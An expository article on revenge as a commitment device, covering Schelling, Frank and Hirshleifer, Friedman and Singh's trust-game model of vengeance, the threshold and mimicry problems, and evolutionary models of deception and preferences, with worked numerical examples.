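# Revenge, honor cultures and vindictive emotions as commitment devices

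## Why would a desire for revenge ever be an advantage?

Revenge means harming someone in return for a harm they did first. The avenger usually loses time or money, or risks injury, and revenge does not undo the original damage. This puzzles economists and evolutionary biologists, who expect people to avoid losses that bring no benefit. In the second half of the twentieth century, several scholars independently proposed that the benefit comes before anyone has done any harm, because people tend to leave alone someone who will retaliate whatever the consequences. If they are right, anger and the desire for revenge work as a commitment device, meaning something that guarantees a later action, or penalizes failing to take it, so that others can count on it now.

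### A threat nobody believes

The economist Robert Frank describes a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle stray into his wheat. As Ridley (1996) retells it in *Virtue is a grace*, the farmer cannot deter the neighbour by threatening to sue, because a lawsuit would cost more than the damage. If, to use invented figures, the cattle ate $500 of wheat and a lawsuit cost $2,000 in fees, the farmer would spend $2,000 to recover $500.

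Once the cattle have eaten the wheat, the farmer ends up $2,000 down if he sues and $500 down if he drops the matter, so a farmer who cares only about money drops it. The neighbour can work this out beforehand, so he lets the cattle in. He does so even if the farmer has sworn to sue, because swearing doesn't change either figure. Game theorists use the term backward induction for this kind of reasoning from the last move to the first. They call a threat credible when others expect the threatener to carry it out if they ignore it, so the farmer's threat is not credible.

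Now suppose the farmer can't bear to let a wrong pass, and getting even is worth more to him than the extra $1,500 that suing costs. He would sue, and the neighbour would have to pay for the wheat and for a lawyer of his own. Expecting this, the neighbour keeps the gate shut. The farmer with the temper avoids the $500 loss that the sensible farmer suffers, and he never has to pay for a lawsuit. This is deterrence, which means preventing a harm by making others expect to suffer for causing it.

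Real people behave somewhere between the two farmers. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, had 294 participants play games with this structure for money. In one version the first player could share, keeping $7 and leaving the second player $13, or grab, keeping $17 and leaving $3. After a grab the second player could accept the $3 or punish, which wiped out both players' money. Under backward induction, the second player takes the $3, so the first player grabs. But when the players could not send each other messages, first players shared about 41% of the time across all versions of the game, and second players punished 30% of the grabs they faced. In the simplest game, when punishing cost only $1, second players punished 65% of grabs and first players shared 68% of the time. When it cost $5, both figures fell to about 8%. People will pay to get even, but most have a limit,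 and first players seem to know roughly where it is.

Dufwenberg and colleagues also model the effect of anger. They write the second player's satisfaction as her own money minus θ × (her frustration) × (the other player's money), where θ is how strongly she wants to hurt whoever frustrated her. Her frustration is the gap between what she expected to get and the best she can still get. If she expected the first player to share, her frustration after a grab is 13 − 3 = 10. Accepting leaves her with $3 and the first player with $17, so her satisfaction is 3 − θ × 10 × 17. Punishing gives her 0, so she punishes whenever θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018, which means a very small taste for revenge is enough. If she expected a grab all along, her frustration is zero and she takes the $3 however large θ is.

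So whether a person retaliates can depend on what she expected to happen. This means spoken threats can work even though backward induction predicts they won't. If both players believe a threat will work, defying it comes as a greater shock, and the second player becomes angry enough to carry it out. In the sessions where the second player could write to the first before play, the sharing rate rose to 58%. In the simplest game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. Second players who had threatened punished 43% of grabs, against 18% for those who had not, though some of that gap may arise because punitive people are more likely to send threats. Even those who had threatened left most grabs unpunished.

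### Tying one's own hands

The idea that a person can gain by having fewer options comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and is older than the work on anger. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. If the seller knows this, the buyer has trouble insisting on $16,000, because he would clearly rather pay more than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. Paying even $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or have no sale.

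The buyer has won by giving up the freedom to pay more. As Schelling put it, "weakness is often strength" in bargaining. This works only if the buyer cannot get out of the bet and the seller can see this. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled thinking of the idea as a graduate student and then watching it at work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

Schelling went on to apply this idea to threats that would hurt both sides, such as a costly strike over a few cents or an expensive lawsuit for small damages. The threatener wants the other side to give way and has no wish to carry out the threat, before the event or after it. He therefore needs something that will make him go through with it. Schelling suggested that he could stake his reputation, sign a contract, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on following through. The threatener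 might also pretend to want revenge so badly that the damage to himself would not stop him, though Schelling thought this option was probably most open to "the truly revengeful".

A desire for revenge is harder to cancel than the house buyer's bet. As Schelling noticed, the seller can offer the third party a little money to cancel the bet, which puts the buyer back where he began. The neighbour cannot do the same with the farmer's temper, because no third party controls it. Both devices carry the same danger, however. If buyer and seller each bind themselves before hearing what the other has done, there is no sale and both lose. Two farmers who have each sworn never to back down are in the same position, with more at stake than the sale of a house.

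### Emotions as guarantors

Schelling discussed the revengeful person in one sentence, and in the 1980s two economists developed the idea into a theory. Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) proposed that emotions bind people, much as Schelling's buyer binds himself by betting that he won't pay above a certain price. Frank was interested in situations where people do better if they can commit themselves to an action that will look unattractive when the time comes. His leading example is honesty. Someone who blushes when lying will sometimes suffer for it, but people who know that he blushes will trust him.

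Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) extends the argument from promises to threats. It opens with a massacre in the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys, in which the killers gained nothing and brought revenge on themselves. Frank did not claim that such an act is sensible, only that the disposition behind it can be an advantage. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review by Collins (2012), summarizes the core of his argument. Anger pushes people to punish a cheat however much they lose by it, and would-be cheats who know this are less likely to try.

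In *How the Mind Works*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1997) compares passion to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a network of buried bombs that goes off automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union and that nobody can switch off. The machine has to be automatic because no sane government would choose to set it off. Pinker credits Schelling, Hirshleifer and Frank, as well as the biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, with reaching the same basic idea independently.

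An advantage here means a higher material payoff, which is what a person gains or loses in resources or offspring, regardless of how satisfied revenge makes them. Hirshleifer (1993) argued in *The Affections and the Passions* that emotional people can survive in competition with calculating ones only if they come out ahead in material payoff. The farmer in the story above meets this condition because the neighbour stays away, but he would not if he had to sue every month. Whether vengeful people would meet it in a whole population is a question for formal models, such as the one in *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2002).

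Ross and Dumouchel object in *Emotions as strategic signals* that Frank's theory commits him to what the philosopher David Gauthier called constrained maximization. This is roughly the idea that it can be rational to stick to a plan because being the kind of person who does so is beneficial, even when dropping the plan would be better at that moment. They regard other philosophers' criticism of that idea as devastating. The objection is strongest if the avenger strikes while still preferring, all things considered, to let the matter go, and much weaker if anger changes what he wants. The hot-tempered farmer, for example, prefers to sue when the time comes, so ordinary backward induction predicts that he will.

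### What the argument needs

For vengefulness to protect anyone, three things have to be true of it:

1. Other people must be able to see it before they act.
2. It must be hard to fake.
3. It must still operate when revenge no longer pays.

The doomsday machine in the film fails on the first count. The Soviets had not yet told anyone about it, so it deterred nobody. Pinker thinks the need to advertise explains why people who are quick to take revenge also care about honor, and why anger shows on the face. Some experimental evidence supports this. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an online bargaining game in which one player proposed how to divide a dollar and the other could accept the offer or destroy the money. Before making the offer, the proposer saw a written demand and a short video of the other player's face. When the demand was for 70%,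 proposers offered more on average if the face was angry than if it was neutral. When the demand was for 50%, which most people would believe anyway, the face made no difference. Anger apparently made a demand more credible only when the proposer might otherwise have doubted it.

The face belonged to an actress, though, which suggests that emotions can be faked and that the second condition may not hold. If anyone could put on a convincing rage, people could get the protection without ever taking revenge, and others would soon stop taking rage seriously. Pinker guesses that emotions are tied to bodily processes outside voluntary control, such as flushing and trembling, but admits this is unproven. Collins doubts that faking is very hard, pointing to psychopaths who seem trustworthy.

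The third condition is that the anger must survive the discovery that acting on it is a waste. If the farmer calms down as soon as he sees the lawyer's estimate, his neighbour will learn to wait for the estimate. So when deterrence fails, because the neighbour is drunk or misjudges the farmer, the vengeful person takes the loss. Pinker cites Britain's war to recover the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982. By Frank's reckoning, Britain could have given every islander a Scottish castle and a pension for life with the money. The theory predicts a few wasteful acts of revenge, so they don't refute it. They can't support it either, unless someone also counts the attacks that never happened.

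### Neighbours who want different things

People strike back for several reasons, and only some of them fit the argument. Suppose the farmer's neighbour has let the cattle in and is about to emigrate for good, and nobody else will ever hear what happened. Does the farmer still want to hurt him?

If the farmer only wanted to protect next year's wheat, he won't retaliate now that doing so brings no later benefit. His motive was instrumental retaliation, which means striking back only because one expects to gain from it later. If he is vengeful, he will still retaliate, because vengeful people want to harm those who have harmed them for its own sake. A believer in retribution also wants the neighbour to suffer, because he thinks wrongdoers deserve it, whatever the effect on later behaviour. But he should be just as content if a court does the punishing, and he should feel much the same about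 cattle in a stranger's field. Spite is a wish to harm others even without provocation, so a spiteful farmer would have wanted to harm his neighbour before any cattle got loose.

Hirshleifer distinguished spite from vengefulness by dividing emotions into "affections", which are stable goodwill or ill will toward particular people, and "passions", which respond to what people do. Spite doesn't deter, because a neighbour gains nothing by behaving well toward a man who will attack him regardless. Vengefulness can deter because the man's anger depends on how the neighbour behaves.

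### When no anger is necessary

Much punishment needs no emotion. If a farmer and his neighbour will live side by side for thirty years, one costly lawsuit may be worth the expense because it could deter future offences. Schelling pointed out that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private citizen can, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next accident.

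In an example from the economist Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), two players each get 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets 0. If they play once, both are aggressive, since each gets more from aggression whatever the other does. Playing twice doesn't change this, because each will be aggressive in the last round anyway and so can't reward or punish the other for what happened in the first.

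Now suppose the second round is a different game, in which mutual friendliness gives 50 each, mutual aggression gives 20 each, and a player who expects aggression does best by being aggressive too. Each player can now threaten to be aggressive in the second round if the other cheats in the first. The threat is credible because, once both expect aggression, neither gains by being friendly alone. Cheating gains a player 20 in the first round and loses 30 in the second, so anyone who values second-round money at more than two thirds of first-round money will not cheat. The same reasoning applies to dealings that go on indefinitely, where game theorists call it the folk theorem.

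According to Collins, Frank replies that many people are too impatient for this. They give so much weight to present costs that they would skip the lawsuit and regret it later, and anger corrects for their short-sightedness. Collins accepts that emotions can have this effect but thinks plain calculation often does too.

The harder case is when two people will not deal with each other again, as when a robber meets a traveller on an empty road or a neighbour is about to emigrate. A calculating victim then has no credible threat, because he would gain nothing by retaliating. A vengeful victim does have one, provided the other person knows he is vengeful. But a robber who has never met the traveller can judge this only from the traveller's face, perhaps some talk in the last village, and his own beliefs about people from the area.

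## Can vengeful people do better than purely self-interested ones?

The hot-tempered farmer does well because he has one neighbour, who knows his temper. A hot-tempered person who deals with many strangers has a harder time, because some will misjudge him, others will wrong him by accident, and he will spend money getting even each time, which his mild-mannered rivals won't. Vengefulness can spread and last only if vengeful people's average material payoff is at least as high as everyone else's.

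### Tastes guide choices, payoffs decide which tastes spread

Economists study this question with the indirect evolutionary approach. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) credits Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari with pioneering it in 1992. Ordinary evolutionary game theory gives each individual a fixed behaviour, such as "always fight", and works out which behaviours spread. Güth and Yaari instead gave each individual preferences. People choose rationally based on their preferences, and the material payoffs from their choices determine which preferences become more common, because successful people have more children or others copy them.

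Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, in *From Teleology to Evolution*, illustrate the method with a guilty conscience. Someone can exploit a person who trusted him and get 1, or reward that person and get less, say 0.6. If guilt would make exploiting worth only 0.5 to him, he takes the 0.6. The guilt affects his choice but doesn't count toward his success, which is 0.6. Someone without a conscience gets 1 in the same position. So a conscience can spread only if it changes how other people behave, for example by making them more willing to trust its owner.

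In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) modelled vengeful people and found that they can have more reproductive success than others. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) applies the same method to AI systems with moral preferences.

### A trust game with room for revenge

The model in *Equilibrium Vengeance*, by the economists Daniel Friedman and Nirvikar Singh, begins with two strangers who meet once. The first, the truster, can opt out, which leaves both with 0, or she can trust her partner. If he honours her trust, each gets 1. If he betrays it, he gets 2 and she gets −1. A self-interested partner betrays, so a truster who foresees this opts out, and both get 0 when they could have had 1.

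Friedman and Singh then let the truster hit back. After a betrayal she can inflict harm h on her partner, and each unit of harm costs her c. She also has a taste for revenge, v, which is zero in a purely self-interested person. Her satisfaction after a betrayal is

−1 − ch + v ln h

where −1 is her loss from the betrayal, ch is the price of revenge, and v ln h is the pleasure of it. The logarithm (ln) means that each extra unit of harm pleases her less than the one before. She adds harm until the pleasure from a little more, which is v/h per unit, equals its price, c. She therefore chooses h = v/c, and her revenge costs her c × v/c = v. So v measures both how much she wants revenge and how much she spends on it.

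A partner who betrays her now keeps 2 − v/c, while one who honours her trust gets 1, so betrayal leaves the partner worse off when v is greater than c.

For example, suppose each unit of harm costs the truster half a unit, so c = 0.5. A truster with v = 0.4 would inflict 0.8 of harm. Her partner would keep 1.2 after betraying her, more than the 1 he would get by honouring her trust, so he would betray her and she does best to opt out. A truster with v = 0.6 would inflict 1.2 of harm, leaving her partner with only 0.8 if he betrayed her. He would therefore honour her trust, so she can safely trust him, and each gets 1. She never has to spend the 0.6. Her partner also benefits from her vengefulness, since he would have got nothing if she had opted out.

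### Accidents and misjudged strangers

So far nobody actually takes revenge, so a taste for it doesn't lower anyone's payoff. Friedman and Singh therefore add two kinds of error. First, people sometimes do the opposite of what they intended. A truster who meant to opt out twists an ankle and has to depend on a stranger, or a partner who meant to keep his word oversleeps. Second, people misjudge each other's tempers. In their example, each player makes the first kind of error 5% of the time, and partners mistake a vengeful truster for a mild one, or the reverse, 10% of the time. Some trusters have v = 2 and the rest have v = 0. With c still at 0.5, a vengeful truster gives up 2 units of payoff to inflict 4 units of harm, so a betrayal leaves her with −3.

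The outcome depends on how common vengeful people are. Friedman and Singh look for equilibria, situations where nobody could do better by acting differently. If between 0.2% and 13.6% of trusters are vengeful, there is an equilibrium in which only the vengeful choose to trust, and partners honour the trust of those who look vengeful but betray those who look mild. This works even though vengeful people are rare, because mild people have mostly opted out, so a truster who looks vengeful probably is.

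In this equilibrium, a partner betrays a vengeful truster 14% of the time, because he either misjudges her or makes a mistake. When she trusts, she averages 0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × (−3) = 0.44. She opts out by mistake 5% of the time, which lowers her overall average to 0.418. A mild truster trusts only by mistake, 5% of the time, and her partner then betrays her 86% of the time, so she averages −0.036.

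If more than 75% of trusters are vengeful, everyone trusts and partners try to honour that trust, even when the truster looks mild, because a mild-looking stranger may well be a vengeful one they have misjudged. At exactly 75%, a mild-looking truster has a one-in-four chance of being vengeful. Betraying one gains the partner 1 but carries a one-in-four chance of losing 4 to revenge, so on average he breaks even. Above 75%, revenge is more likely and he loses on average.

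The only betrayals left are accidents, and a vengeful truster still pays 2 to avenge each one. She therefore earns less on average than a mild truster, who is equally protected but never pays for revenge.

| Average material payoff | Vengeful people are rare | Vengeful people are a large majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vengeful truster (v = 2) | 0.418 | 0.760 |
| Mild truster (v = 0) | −0.036 | 0.855 |

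Vengeful people gain most when partners can tell them apart from mild people. Once vengeful people are so common that partners treat every stranger with caution, mild people are protected too, and they do better because they leave the revenge to others.

### Where the population ends up

If the more successful type keeps spreading, vengeful people become more common when they are rare and less common when they exceed 75%, so neither situation can last. Friedman and Singh therefore look for long-run equilibria, in which every surviving type earns the same and no other type could earn more. Their game has only two such equilibria.

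In one equilibrium, nobody is vengeful. Partners betray anyone who trusts them, so nobody trusts on purpose and nobody gains anything. A few vengeful newcomers would do worse than the rest, because when they trusted someone by accident and were betrayed, they would lose still more by taking revenge.

The other is a lasting mixture of vengeful and mild people, in which most trust is given and honoured. With v still at 2 and the same error rates, the mixture settles at 75% vengeful. Partners mostly ignore appearances, but about 8% of the time, according to the paper's formulas, they go by them and betray anyone who looks mild. These betrayals fall mainly on people who really are mild, and that loss exactly offsets what vengeful people lose by avenging accidents. Both types average about 0.73, far better than in a population without vengeance.

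The paper leaves open whether a real population would settle into this mixture. In its computer simulations, populations that started near the mixture stayed close to it.

In the full model, the strength of the taste for revenge, v, can also change. Strangers recognize a stronger taste more easily, but each act of revenge then lowers the avenger's own payoff more. Friedman and Singh assume that the chance of misjudging a vengeful person is ½ × exp(−kv²), where k measures how sharply people perceive each other's tempers. The chance is ½ when v is zero and falls toward zero as v grows, faster when k is large.

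They prove that the long-run strength of vengefulness falls as perception sharpens. If strangers are good at reading tempers, a moderate one is enough to deter them, and anything stronger is wasted expense. Solving their equations for three values of k gives these results:

| k | Chance of misjudging someone with v = 1 | Long-run v of vengeful people | Chance of misjudging those people |
|---|---|---|---|
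| 0.1 | 45% | 4.5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 2.8 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 34% | 1.7 | 16% |

In the last column, better perception leads to more misjudgments, not fewer, because vengeful people have become so much milder that they are harder to tell apart from everyone else. In all three cases, with c = 0.5, roughly two thirds of the trusters are vengeful.

The proof covers values of k up to about 0.6 and requires mistakes to be fairly rare. When k is 0.1, the lasting mixture exists only if people make mistakes less than about 13% of the time. If mistakes were more common, vengeful people would lose too much by taking revenge that deterred nobody.

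### Why a little vengefulness is worse than none

The mixture explains how vengefulness could persist, but not how it could start. If everyone starts out purely self-interested, the first slightly vengeful person is at a disadvantage.

Suppose for simplicity that strangers read tempers perfectly, while c stays at 0.5 and people still make mistakes 5% of the time. A truster with no taste for revenge opts out, but averages −0.045 because she sometimes trusts by accident. A truster with v = 0.4 also opts out and averages −0.064. Partners betray her just as often, since the 0.8 harm she would inflict is too small to deter them, and she loses another 0.4 each time she retaliates. A truster with v = 0.6 averages about 0.83.

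So the average falls as v rises from zero, jumps when v passes 0.5, and then slowly falls again. If tastes change in small steps from one generation to the next, a population that starts at zero will never reach the jump, because each step toward it makes people worse off. Friedman and Singh (2003), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, call this the threshold problem.

The slow decline beyond the jump is also a problem, because people do slightly better by being a little less vengeful, as long as they stay above the threshold. A truster with v = 1 averages about 0.81, slightly less than one with v = 0.6, though neither is ever betrayed on purpose. *Negative Reciprocity* (2003) describes a harsher version, in which players choose simultaneously and cannot see each other's tempers. If s is the share of people who cooperate, a cooperator with taste v averages 2s − 1 − v(1 − s). Unless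 everyone cooperates, a smaller v always gives a higher payoff. Strangers who cannot see a person's temper treat her the same whatever it is, so a vengeful temper only lowers her payoff.

### How small groups could get vengeance started

To solve the threshold problem, Friedman and Singh propose that vengefulness began among people who saw each other every day. Suppose the truster and her partner keep meeting and taking turns in the two roles. If he betrays her, he gets 2 − v/c now and nothing afterwards, because she will no longer cooperate with him. If he honours her trust, he gets 1 now and 1 on each later occasion. Let δ be the value he puts on the next occasion relative to this one, given his patience and the chance that they meet again. He then does better by honouring her trust if δ is greater than (c − v)/(2c − v).

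With no vengefulness, δ must be greater than a half, but with c = 0.5 and v = 0.4 it need only be greater than one sixth. Vengefulness that was too weak to deter a stranger therefore deters even a rather impatient neighbour, who would also lose a useful relationship by cheating. Some people who would have cheated a mild neighbour will keep their word to a slightly vengeful one, and she can gain more from this than she loses by occasionally taking revenge. Members of a small group can also punish at less loss to themselves than strangers can, by telling everyone what happened and dealing with someone else, which lowers c and therefore the threshold for δ.

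This explains how a vengeful temper can benefit someone among neighbours, but it doesn't yet explain a temper strong enough to deter strangers, who have never met the avenger and won't meet her again. Friedman and Singh suggest that strangers judge her by her group. For example, they write that a stranger meeting one of them on a train in India would try to find out his family's village and surname, because these are harder to disguise than personal details. But each member is tempted to let others maintain the group's good reputation. Friedman and Singh argue that groups prevent this by giving lower status to members who don't take revenge when they should, and that status affects who gets the best land or the most desirable marriage partners.

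In their model, people end up somewhat less vengeful than the group demands, because falling a little short barely lowers their status and spares them some of the burden of taking revenge. Groups therefore demand more than they need. For example, a group might hold that the proper level of v is 3 while its members behave as if it were 2. Groups whose members do well grow or attract imitators, so over time the demand adjusts until members' actual behaviour is about right for dealing with outsiders.

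This solution relies heavily on assumptions that the paper does not derive, especially that the rest of the group loses almost nothing by lowering someone's status. The paper also acknowledges that a huge number of long-run outcomes are possible when group members can punish one another at little loss to themselves. The model shows that a norm of revenge could sustain itself, but not that it would.

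### Revenge that harms rivals more than the avenger

In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (1998), Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler show that vengefulness can spread in small groups even when nobody can tell who is vengeful. They use a simplified ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder either half of 2 units or a small amount, ε, and keeps the rest. The responder can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Self-interested responders accept any offer. Vengeful ones reject the small one because hurting the proposer is worth more to them than ε. Players know how many people in the group are vengeful but not who they are.

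In a group of ten where ε is 0.1 and nearly everyone is self-interested, all ten make the small offer. Everyone plays everyone else twice, once in each role. As a responder, a vengeful member rejects nine offers and gives up 0.9. As a proposer, he faces one more person who accepts small offers than a self-interested member does, because nobody plays against himself. That extra acceptance is worth 1.9, so he earns 1.0 more overall than a self-interested member.

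In a group of thirty he would still gain 1.9 from this but would give up 2.9 as a responder, so he would fall behind. The threshold is a group size of 2/ε, which is 20 people here. In smaller groups, vengeful people become more common until they make up roughly half the group. At that point, even self-interested proposers offer an even split for fear of rejection, everyone earns the same, and neither type spreads any further. Huck and Oechssler extend the result to a population of any size, provided that it consists of groups that split up before reaching the threshold.

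Their model has no threshold problem, since the first vengeful person already does better than his neighbours. But he loses in absolute terms whenever he rejects an offer, and comes out ahead only because his rivals lose more. The effect is close to that of spite, although he harms only those who have treated him badly.

The result also requires that avengers give up very little for the harm they do. Giving up 0.1 to deprive someone of 1.9 means giving up about 0.05 per unit of harm. At the 0.5 per unit in Friedman and Singh's example, ε would be two thirds, and the group would have to be smaller than three people. Another restriction, which Friedman and Singh point out, is that with only two possible offers, nobody can give up less by being slightly less vengeful than others.

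Huck and Oechssler also tried the ordinary evolutionary approach, in which each person inherits a fixed rule for making and answering offers. They got the opposite result, with unfair offers almost all the time, because proposers who follow a fixed rule don't respond when more people become vengeful. If everyone offers an even split and would reject anything less, people who accept everything can spread, since they do just as well as everyone else when nobody makes unfair offers. Once there are enough of them, unfair proposers prosper. Vengeful responders might become common again, but the proposers would keep making unfair offers until a new, fairer type happened to appear. Vengefulness deters only proposers who look ahead, as they do in the indirect approach, where they see that rejections have become likely and change their offers at once.

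### Almost any departure from self-interest can help

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves a much more general result than those for the trust game and the ultimatum game, two simple games that could have been chosen because revenge does well in them. In almost every game where players can adjust their actions by small amounts, and for almost any way in which a player's aims could differ from her material payoff, some degree of that difference raises her material payoff, provided that the other players can observe it. Under these conditions, evolution will not produce a population of pure payoff-maximizers.

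One explanation is that a bias affects a player in two ways. It changes what she does, which lowers her payoff, and it changes what others do in response. When the bias is small, the first effect is tiny because small deviations from the best action hardly matter, but the second effect usually isn't.

A textbook example with two competing firms illustrates this. The price of their product is 12 minus the total number of units they make, and making them is free. If both firms maximize profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm's boss overestimates the price by 0.3 and the other firm knows this, she makes 4.2 units. If her rival still made 4, she would earn 15.96, so her error would cost her 0.04. But the rival expects her to make more and cuts back to 3.9, so she earns 16.38. The rival's cutback adds 0.42 to her profit, about ten times the direct loss from her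 error.

Depending on the game, the helpful bias in the theorem may be altruism, spite, overconfidence or something else, and not necessarily vengefulness. The companion paper *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) lists models in which envy or a concern for fairness, social status or doing better than others survives. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) shows that caring about the other player's payoff can evolve and sustain cooperation in one-off games with two players and two actions, if everyone knows everyone's preferences. So the theorem supports Frank's general idea that emotions can benefit the people who have them by changing how others behave, but it leaves open which emotions do.

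It also excludes games like Friedman and Singh's, where the partner has only two options. He betrays until the other player's taste for revenge, v, passes c, and then he stops. The threshold problem arises because the second of the two effects, the change in the partner's behaviour, is missing for small values of v. If partners could betray by degrees, such as by returning a bit less than they owe, a mild temper might improve their behaviour slightly, and vengefulness could grow gradually.

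Computer simulations also offer some evidence. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of players who adjusted their strategies over many rounds of a game in which each could pay 1 to give the other 2. When both players adopted only changes that raised their own payoff, about 6% of pairs ended up cooperating. When one player tried to raise the pair's total payoff and keep the two payoffs close, most pairs ended up cooperating.

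The rules for learning then competed with each other. The selfish rule won when players could change their rule about as often as their strategy. When rules changed much more slowly, other players had time to adapt to them, and other rules displaced the selfish one in most of the classic games tested. The fair-minded players were not vengeful, but the result should also apply to tempers, because people would have little reason to adjust to a temper that could be dropped as easily as a tactic.

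All these results except Huck and Oechssler's depend on other people having some idea of what a player is like, or at least what her group is like. Heifetz and colleagues note that in several models where nobody can observe anyone's preferences, pure self-interest is stable. Even where people can observe them, *Coevolution of deception and preferences* points to the danger from mimics, who display a preference but avoid the losses that come from acting on it.

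## What happens when vengefulness can be hidden or faked?

A mimic looks vengeful but never takes revenge. In the earlier trust game, where harm costs half a unit and people make mistakes 5% of the time, a truster with v = 0.6 averaged about 0.83. A mimic who looks just like her averages about 0.86, because partners honour his trust as often as hers and he spends nothing on revenge after the occasional mistake. If partners could see that he isn't vengeful, he would average −0.045.

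### Viceroys and Monarchs

Friedman and Singh call this the Viceroy problem, after a butterfly. Monarch butterflies eat toxic milkweed, which makes them taste foul, and birds learn to leave their bright wings alone. In the textbook story, the Viceroy has the same wings without the diet. (Many biologists now think that Viceroys taste bad too, but the argument only needs a harmless copy.)

Viceroys spread while they are rare, since birds avoid anything that looks like a Monarch. Once they are common, a hungry bird does better to bite first and spit out whatever tastes bad. The bird eats the Viceroys it bites, so if Monarchs can survive a bite, the two species can live side by side. If Monarchs can't survive a bite, Friedman and Singh suggest, they might stay ahead of their mimics by migrating, or Viceroys might become poisonous themselves.

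By contrast, testing people by betraying them hurts genuine avengers more than mimics. A betrayed mimic loses 1, while a betrayed avenger loses 1 plus whatever she gives up to take revenge. So when suspicious partners start testing fierce-looking strangers, the mimics' share keeps growing. If genuine avengers have v = 2, partners do better to honour a fierce-looking stranger's trust as long as more than a quarter of such strangers are genuine. Below a quarter, partners betray them all, and looking fierce no longer protects anyone, including the mimics.

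Friedman and Singh know of no way to solve both the mimicry problem and the threshold problem in a large population of strangers. In a small group mimicry soon fails, because accidents give everyone a chance to see who really retaliates. Outsiders see much less and cannot inspect a man's temper directly, so they judge him by his group, and the group has to stop others from copying its appearance.

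A vengeful group could use a signal that is harder for impostors to produce than for genuine members. Friedman and Singh's example is a tattoo, which would be too painful for anyone who isn't tough. But a tattoo shows that its owner can stand pain, not that he is willing to ruin himself to get even. It would keep impostors out only if mild people found the pain harder to bear than vengeful people do. A group could also keep changing its signals, or punish impostors. Friedman and Singh describe Indian villages where higher castes enforce codes of dress so that people from lower castes can't pass as members. They add that such codes are hard to enforce in large towns, where passing is more common.

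### When nobody can see anyone's temper

If mimicry became perfect, partners couldn't tell vengeful people from mild ones by their looks, so they would treat everyone alike. Mild people would then do better than vengeful ones, as they did when vengeful people were a large majority. This time, though, partners couldn't single out mild people to betray, so mild people would keep spreading until vengeful people made up less than a quarter of the population. At that point partners would gain by betraying people, and people would stop trusting them.

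This outcome depends on random matching in a large population. There, a vengeful person's partners are no more cautious than anyone else's, and her own temper adds almost nothing to the general fear of revenge. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, the economists Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin note two exceptions. Altruism and some other unselfish preferences can survive even when hidden if people tend to meet others like themselves. Hidden spite can survive in small populations, as revenge did in Huck and Oechssler's groups of fewer than twenty.

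Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2001) showed that, under fairly broad conditions, evolution favours people who care only about their own material payoff when nobody knows anyone else's preferences and small groups form at random from a large population. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) varied how accurately people can tell what others' preferences are. They found that a lasting outcome must be an equilibrium in material payoffs when preferences are invisible, and must be efficient, meaning it gives the players the largest possible total payoff, when preferences are fully visible. In the trust game with accidents, the only equilibrium in material payoffs is for trusters to opt out, while the efficient outcome is for people to trust and keep their word.

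Without the accidents, vengeful people would earn exactly as much as mild people, and nobody would find out who was which. Heller and Mohlin cite a 2013 model by Gamba that relies on this kind of ignorance. Her players can keep false beliefs about situations that never arise, so preferences other than self-interest can evolve even though other players cannot observe them.

### When the ability to deceive evolves too

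In these results, observability is fixed, but the skills of reading and faking a temper also evolve. Heller and Mohlin therefore give each person a level of cunning as well as preferences, and a higher level reduces fitness more. People meet at random. When their levels differ, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences and can make him believe anything about what she will do. In all other meetings, each sees the other's preferences and plays accordingly.

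Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost every game of this kind only efficient outcomes can last. Suppose the most cunning people in a population settled for an inefficient outcome with one another. A newcomer who treated everyone else exactly as they do, but cooperated with her own kind, would earn more than they do, and her type would spread. The economist Arthur Robson called this a secret handshake. The result holds even if fooling less cunning people takes little effort and always works.

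Heller and Mohlin prove that, in games where players can punish each other, an efficient outcome lasts only if the most anyone could gain by departing from it is smaller than the "effective cost of deception". This is the smallest value, across all levels of cunning, of the cost of a level divided by the chance that it fools the least cunning people.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two people get 3 each by cooperating and one who cheats gets 4. If enough cunning to fool a simple person half the time costs 0.2, the effective cost per successful deception is 0.4. A deceiver then gains 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, so deceivers spread and cooperation breaks down. If the same cunning costs 0.6, the effective cost is 1.2, the deceiver loses 0.1 on average, and cooperation survives. Cooperation can therefore withstand deceivers if the gain from cheating is small compared with the effort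 of deceiving convincingly.

In some games, honest and deceptive people can coexist. Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population of rock-paper-scissors players in which cunning players beat simpler ones, but the fitness they gain by winning exactly offsets the fitness they lose by being cunning.

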